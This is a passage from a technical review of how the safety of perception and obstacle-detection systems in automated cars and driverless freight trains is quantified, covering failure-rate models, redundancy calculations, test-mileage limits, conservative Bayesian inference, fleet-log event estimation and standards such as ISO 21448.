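Collision rates can also be estimated by measuring how often a car is in a situation where a perception error could cause a collision. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the traffic is dangerous at that moment, then adds the results over speed ranges and kinds of error. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, which here are collisions.

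They took traffic data from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking or if the car would reach it within five seconds. Situations were dangerous 31% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h and 12% above that, or about 20% overall. By their calculation, human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To match that rate, an automated car could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours.

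To estimate the error rate, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of non-motorway recordings from the Lyft dataset. The detector made three severe misses, lasting 17 images in all. They treat every image as a new situation, so they count 17 errors, or 12.1 an hour (the paper prints "per second"), and arrive at one severe collision every 25 minutes. Counting three events instead would give one every 2.3 hours. Both figures rest on three misses, so they illustrate the method but do not measure safety. The calculation also assumes that missing an object in a single image in dangerous traffic leads to a collision, which a tracker would normally prevent. Oboril and colleagues plan to include the duration of errors.

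The multiplication assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous traffic than elsewhere. Rain is a counterexample because it lengthens stopping distances and makes vehicles harder to see. The safety-case template by Salay and colleagues handles this better because it uses the miss rate within each situation.

Oboril and colleagues leave out false detections because these are much less dangerous on the motorways they studied. If a false detection makes the car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h, a severe collision follows only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away.

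#### Working backwards from an accepted rate

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from an acceptable accident rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is based on US accident statistics, and derive how often a detector may miss a vehicle at each distance. They replayed HighD traffic with a standard driving model, made the following car overlook the vehicle ahead for a set time, and recorded which situations ended in a collision. For misses lasting one second, the permitted rates include:

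| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25–50 m | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50–75 m | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100–125 m | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 175–200 m | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

A detector is thus allowed to miss vehicles at the far end of its range about 300 times as often as those right in front. Yu and colleagues chose the rates that minimize the total test distance. For small rates, this is a version of the square-root rule for allocating tests, so if a miss is four times as likely to cause a collision in one band as in another, the permitted miss rate in that band is half as high.

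Yu and colleagues also set limits for errors in a detected object's position. Under the driving model, a car at 130 km/h approaching one at 80 km/h needs a gap of 109 metres. If the detector places the slower car 17 metres too far away, the two can collide with a speed difference of 50 km/h, the highest that Yu and colleagues accept. This limit is lenient, since Oboril and colleagues class any speed difference above 30 km/h as likely to cause severe or fatal injuries.

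Yu and colleagues then divide the requirement for 25 to 50 metres between a camera detector and a laser detector that both feed a tracker. They worsen or improve each detector's output in steps of 1%, fit a linear formula to the effect on the tracker, and solve it for a tracker miss rate of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. A fit to such coarse steps is unlikely to be accurate to a few parts in a million. Their final check compares this hourly requirement with a measured miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per image. At ten images a second, that rate would mean about five missed images an hour, while the requirement allows one miss in 170,000 hours. The test recordings contain 5,793 images, less than ten minutes of driving, which is too little to show compliance whatever the result. The distance table can still help a team decide where to look for misses.

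### Six channels on a freight train

Car makers and railways can reduce their dependence on a single detector by adding others. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate the hazard rate of such a design for unstaffed freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They chose this limit because they found no published failure rates for cameras on faster trains.

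The design has three camera modules. Each module has one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing, and it reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. A voter stops the train unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from hardware faults, which barely affect the result, the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice in 24 hours:

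1. Both channels of a module miss the obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
3. Multiplied by 2/24 per hour, this gives a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, corresponding to safety integrity level 3, so the design passes by a factor of almost 300. This result depends on the 4% figure and on the assumption that the six channels fail independently, and no test of a real six-channel system supports it.

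#### What fog does to the margin

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all the cameras at once. They expect at least one channel to detect this and raise an alarm that stops the train, because consecutive images without recognisable shapes look identical. This is plausible for dense fog, but in lighter fog the cameras still record shapes, though fainter ones, and the check may not trigger.

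Suppose 2% of obstacles appear in light fog, where each channel misses 50% of them, compared with 3.06% in clear weather. The average miss rate is still 4%, so testing a single channel would not reveal the problem. Even if the six channels fail independently in fog, all of them miss the obstacle in 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of foggy cases. The hazard rate becomes 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 76,000 times the calculated value and 260 times the tolerable rate.

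If the fog is milder but has the same 2% share, the design stays within the limit as long as each channel misses no more than about 20% of obstacles in it. Obstacles that no camera can recognise are a greater threat. The six channels together may miss only 1.2 obstacles in a million, so one such obstacle in 100,000, such as a grey boulder at dusk, would exceed the limit several times over. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners, which would help most in these cases.

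They also propose a statistical test for independence. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the team retrains the network. They report no results from this test, and it is doubtful that it examines the right thing. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test might reject channels that work properly. Two channels could also look at different pixels and still both miss the boulder. Comparing the channels' misses on the same labelled images, separately for each weather partition, would be more direct.

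Independent channels cause more unnecessary stops, because a false detection in any one of them can stop the train. If each of the six reported a phantom obstacle once in 100 hours, the train would make about six emergency stops in that time. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as one of the typical safety goals.

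#### Which target should the train meet?

Railway engineers disagree on how reliable obstacle detection has to be. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% probability of failure per obstacle appropriate. At two obstacles a day, that is 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than 8,000 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues allow. One argument for a lenient target is that human drivers cannot avoid most collisions either. A 2024 analysis of railway accidents, which Thomas and Conrad cite, found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, since they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time.

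With the 1% target, the independence of the channels matters much less. In the fog example, a single module with two channels would miss about 0.6% of obstacles, so it would meet the target without the other two modules.

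## How low a rate can be demonstrated

Whether testing alone can demonstrate a rate depends on how low the rate is. Showing with 95% confidence that a train misses at most 1% of obstacles takes about 300 independent approaches without a miss. Showing with the same confidence that it has at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, the limit that Gleirscher and colleagues apply, takes 30 million hours without one, or about 3,400 years for a single train running continuously.

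### What testing alone can show

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated the testing time for aircraft systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A 10⁻⁹ probability that a system fails during a ten-hour flight means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a more precise estimate would take longer.

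Repairing faults as they are found does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

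Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure, so an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

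Other engineers later claimed that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on the failure probability that can be demonstrated, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two researchers replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubt remained about the test equipment and the program that judges each result, which for a detector are the simulator and the labels.

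For road vehicles, the best-known sum comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths in the test, the mileage that supports the same rate at 95% confidence is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that automated cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

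Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles with passengers and no driver by the end of 2025, and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace the total would have passed 275 million by the middle of 2026. But 275 million miles is only enough to show that the cars match human drivers, and only if there are no deaths over that distance. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's calculation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the 5 billion figure for relying on a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

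For the car with automatic emergency braking, a thousand test cars driving eight hours a day collect 2.9 million hours in a year. If no hazardous event occurs, that supports a rate of at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour. A million customers' cars driving an hour a day without a hazardous event would support a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour after a year, but this evidence would come only after the system is on sale, and it would depend on every failure being noticed.

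### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers take precautions when they develop a braking system, so they have some confidence in it before the first test drive. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by one of the researchers behind conservative Bayesian inference, makes this point and considers how much driving adds to the claims that engineers could already make. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the parts of the prior they can justify and assumes the worst case for the rest.

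For approaches to trucks in rain, the calculation might go as follows:

1. Choose the claim. The team wants to be 95% confident that the detector fails in at most one encounter in 10,000.
2. State the beliefs that evidence supports. From earlier tests and similar detectors, the team is 90% confident that this one meets its development target of one failure in 100,000. It says nothing about how that 90% is spread below the target, or the other 10% above it.
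3. Find the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. If the test produces no failures, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the target, where a good detector is as bad as it can be. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is still fairly likely.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence in the claim is 0.9e^(−0.00001n) / (0.9e^(−0.00001n) + 0.1e^(−0.0001n)).
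5. Raise n until the result reaches 95%, which happens at about 8,300 encounters.

The zero-failure rule requires 30,000 encounters for the same claim. With these confidence levels, the number of encounters the team needs is 0.75 divided by the difference between the claimed rate and the target rate, so the advantage over the zero-failure rule disappears as the claim approaches the target. To claim 1.1 failures in 100,000, the team would need about 747,000 encounters, compared with 272,000 under the zero-failure rule.

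The 90% also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini estimate a new product's chance of meeting its target from the record of earlier products developed with the same method, using the formula that Herd and colleagues apply to detections. If eight out of eight earlier products met their targets, the new one has a chance of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, of meeting its own. But nobody could have verified that the earlier products met very low targets, so the figure usually comes from expert judgement.

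### After the first failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a failure occurs but the log does not record its type. Its example is a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, much as a detector can report a truck that isn't there or miss a real one.

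Salako and Muhammad assess the monitor within a single operational slice, such as dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres a second, with one software version. The monitor's accuracy target is at most 1.09 wrong decisions in ten billion. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets this target and must reach 95% confidence. Salako and Muhammad chose these values for illustration and did not derive them from a hazard rate for the whole car.

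As long as no failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the assessor can tell the two types apart. The same number of correct decisions is enough either way. Suppose the monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions that restores the 95% varies enormously:

| What the assessor knows and believes | Further correct decisions needed |
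|---|---|
| Type of the failure unknown | about 10 billion |
| Type known, and each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | more than 10 trillion |
| Type known, and only the total failure probability has a lower limit | no number is enough |

If the failure was a needless intervention, the confidence drops to zero and stays there. The beliefs in the last row allow for a monitor that meets its target and never intervenes needlessly, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on such a monitor. One needless intervention proves that the car does not have that monitor.

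The beliefs in the middle row exclude a monitor that never intervenes needlessly, but they allow one that does so once in 10¹⁵ decisions. The observed failure is then possible but extremely surprising, so the assessor needs a great deal of evidence to outweigh it. The result is sensitive to this lower limit, which nobody can measure. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would, by the paper's formula, reduce the extra evidence needed from about 15 times the original 900 billion decisions to about 6 times.

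An assessor who does not know a failure's type gets the easiest requirement, so a calculation meant to be cautious gives an advantage to those with poor logs. Salako and Muhammad remedy this by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest, which takes three calculations for two failures of unknown type. A better log avoids the problem, although deciding whether an intervention was needless often requires simulating what would have happened without it.

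All these figures assume that decisions are independent, but neighbouring decisions in the same traffic are related. One car making ten decisions a second would need about 2,850 years to make 900 billion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to related outcomes. Salako and Muhammad later modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence. They found that failure-free evidence raises the assessor's worst-case confidence only up to a point. Beyond that, confidence falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures could also mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions. Counting whole encounters removes much of the dependence, but encounters during the same week of dry weather are still related.

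### Event rates from fleet logs

Once cars are in service, the manufacturer can compare its estimate with what happens on the road. The logs are far too long for people to watch. In *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), Waymo describes how it estimates the rate of events such as collisions or unnecessary slowing:

1. Programs search the logs for possible events, with settings that let through many false alarms in order to lose as few real events as possible.
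2. A first group of reviewers looks at a random sample of these candidates and discards the obvious false alarms.
3. More expert groups check samples of what is left, and the last group decides which events are real.
4. Analysts scale up the confirmed events to allow for the candidates that nobody reviewed, and divide by the miles driven.

Suppose the programs find 2,000 candidates in ten million miles, and each of three groups checks half of what it receives. The first group checks 1,000 and passes on 200, the second checks 100 and passes on 20, and the experts check 10 and confirm 4. Each confirmed event represents 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 events, so the estimate is 32 events, or 3.2 per million miles.

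With four confirmed events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 82. Waymo notes that its most important types of event usually have fewer than five to ten cases, and much of its paper covers how to compute valid intervals for them. For safety-critical events, the paper recommends a method that maintains its stated confidence level but gives a wider interval.

The method assumes that the programs find every real event and that the reviewers make no mistakes. If the programs found only 80% of events, the true rate would be a quarter higher than the estimate. Collisions are hard to overlook because the car's sensors register the impact, but if the detector misses a truck in the next lane, the logs may contain nothing for a program to search for. Fleet logs are therefore a good check on the accident rate but a weaker one on the detector's miss rate.

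Outside researchers have less data. The 2026 insurance paper takes crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but those reports do not include mileage. The paper therefore estimates mileage by interpolating between Waymo's published totals, then divides it among four cities by their share of all miles so far. This gives about 116 million miles, including 46.6 million in Phoenix and 7.3 million in Austin. The resulting crash rates are approximate and are broken down by city but not by rain or fog.

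### The black-box criticism

Most calculations of test mileage use one rate for all roads. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) work out when a manufacturer should continue testing. They assume uniform testing across the ODD and acknowledge that uneven testing can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) uses an invented example to show how wrong those conclusions can be. He calls an assessment black-box if it counts miles and accidents but ignores the driving conditions.

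The example's operational design domain (ODD) has five operating conditions, with expected accident probabilities between 0.13% and 0.66% per mile. These are far higher than for any real car, which keeps the example small. The worst condition makes up 10% of expected driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, with 127 of those miles in the worst condition.

The black-box calculation becomes more optimistic, as expected. Popov's own calculation, which updates both the accident probability in each condition and the exposure weights, becomes more pessimistic. The estimated accident probability in the worst condition falls from 0.66% to 0.47%, but that condition's exposure weight rises from 10% to 22.8%, so the expected accident probability over all conditions rises from 0.229% to 0.245%.

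Popov also compared the confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.2% per mile. Conservative Bayesian inference without the operating conditions raises it from 41% before the drive to 54%, while Popov's model lowers it to 36%, so conservative Bayesian inference is the more optimistic method here. The order reverses if the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives about 0.003%, and Popov's model gives 34%.

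The estimate became more pessimistic after the clean drive only because the weights changed. With the original weights, the expected accident probability would have fallen to 0.195%. Popov treats the 500 miles as a sample of how people will use the car. That is reasonable for customers' cars, but it would mislead a team that had deliberately sent its cars into the worst condition. That team should update the failure probabilities from its tests and take the weights from traffic and weather records.

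Salako and Muhammad answer that the method is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and model the assessor supplies. An assessor who leaves out the operating conditions gets the worst case for a car that has none. This is a fair defence of the method, but in making it they concede Popov's point about how people use it.

The two calculations also differ in how much they assume testing in one condition reveals about another. The black-box model treats a mile in sunshine as just as informative about fog as a mile in fog, while Popov's model treats it as uninformative. For a detector, a mile in sunshine probably gives some information about fog, since a truck with an unusual load is hard to recognise in any weather, but less than a mile in fog does.

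### Exposure weights that shift

Testing more encounters makes the failure probabilities more precise, but it does not determine what conditions the car will meet next year. In the example with three kinds of weather, the detector fails in 3.7 of 10,000 encounters when fog makes up 2% of them. If fog turns out to be twice as common and dry weather correspondingly rarer, the rate becomes

0.88 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00057,

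or 5.7 in 10,000. The rate has gone up by half, although the detector has not changed. Zhao and colleagues list changing profiles, for example because of new roads and roadworks, among the open problems of scenario-based testing.

A team can avoid relying on one profile by computing the bound for the worst profile in a plausible range. For a test without failures, the joint bound was 3.0 times the largest ratio of weight to number of tests. To cover a whole range of profiles, the team uses the highest weight that each partition can have. Suppose fog can make up between 1% and 6% of encounters and rain between 5% and 15%, so that dry weather makes up at most 94%. The two ways of dividing 33,300 tests then give these bounds:

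| Tests (dry / rain / fog) | Fog 2% | Fog 4% | Any profile in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,010 / 6,860 / 3,430 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 29,970 / 2,664 / 666 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Over the whole range, the first allocation supports a bound less than half as high as the second. A manufacturer that monitors how often its cars meet fog can also tell when the real profile has left the range.

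### Conditions nobody listed

A partition missing from the list has no weight and no tests. The simplest protection is to estimate how often the car will encounter conditions outside the list and count each encounter as a failure, as Kläs and colleagues do for signs outside the intended use.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not seen before as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. Suppose a team sorts 100,000 random encounters by the kind of vehicle and finds 20 kinds that appear only once, such as a fairground ride on a trailer. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is then about 2 in 10,000. If the detector failed on every new kind, those failures alone would occur at 40 times the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter that corresponds to safety integrity level 1 for the braking car.

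Counting all new kinds as failures is pessimistic, because a detector may well recognise a trailer it has never seen. But the estimate does not measure how well the detector performs on new kinds, and the team can find out only by collecting examples. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the vehicles and whether that person notices new kinds.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) presents a Waymo dataset of rare driving scenes, which gives a rough idea of how common such scenes are. An automatic search through 6.39 million miles of logs selected 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, or about 0.03% of all the driving. If a detector failed in 1% of these scenes, and they made up the same share of encounters as of miles, they would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to its failure rate, more than half of the level 1 limit. The search could find only scenes that matched criteria written in advance,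 so the 0.03% excludes any rare scenes that the criteria missed.

### Software updates

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the old one. The problem is greater for a neural network because retraining can change every parameter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software probably cannot support a claim about the current version, since nobody can explain how the versions differ. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, consider arguments based on mileage impractical for cars that receive frequent updates. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to the period between significant updates.

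If every update resets the count, the time between updates limits how low a failure rate a team can demonstrate. A thousand test cars that each meet two stopped vehicles an hour, eight hours a day, collect 672,000 encounters in six weeks. With a new version every six weeks, road tests of one version could not show a rate below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter, however many years the team kept testing.

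A team can keep using the old evidence by arguing that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose 300,000 encounters without a failure have made the team 95% confident that the old version fails in at most one encounter in 100,000, and comparisons have made it 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The team can then be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the same limit, because the 5% and 10% doubts combine to at most 15%. More evidence about the old version could raise this confidence to at most 90%.

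The team can use its 85% confidence in a limit of one in 100,000 as the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. About 13,400 new encounters without a failure then give 95% confidence in a limit of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 encounters without the prior. The earlier evidence more than halves the testing needed, but the new limit is ten times higher than the earlier one.

Detectors are easier to retest than complete vehicles, because a team that has stored the images can replay all 300,000 old encounters through the new version. Each reuse weakens the test, so the team has to keep some recordings away from the developers and replace them from time to time.

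A manufacturer can also install the new version in a small part of the fleet first and extend it as evidence accumulates. The manufacturer then needs to know how likely the next stage is to pass without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version with a million failure-free hours has a 95% chance of completing another 53,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case values for these forecasts when the assessor can justify only part of a prior distribution.

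### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the risk and a validation target, the amount of evidence that would show the system meets the criterion. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the confidence level, and has to justify them. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for independent test data but sets no general numerical threshold either. IEC 61508 is more explicit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating software at safety integrity level 4, and states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

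A worked example in ISO 21448 turns an acceptable accident rate into hours of testing. With invented figures, suppose society accepts one injury from needless braking per ten million hours. A vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 5% of those, and 20% of the resulting collisions injure someone. One needless braking in a thousand then causes an injury, so the car may brake needlessly at most once per 10,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 test hours with no needless braking.

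The calculation assumes a single environment with a constant rate. If fog is more common where customers drive than it was in the test, the 30,000 hours no longer support the claim, just as a random sample of encounters does not represent a foggier region.
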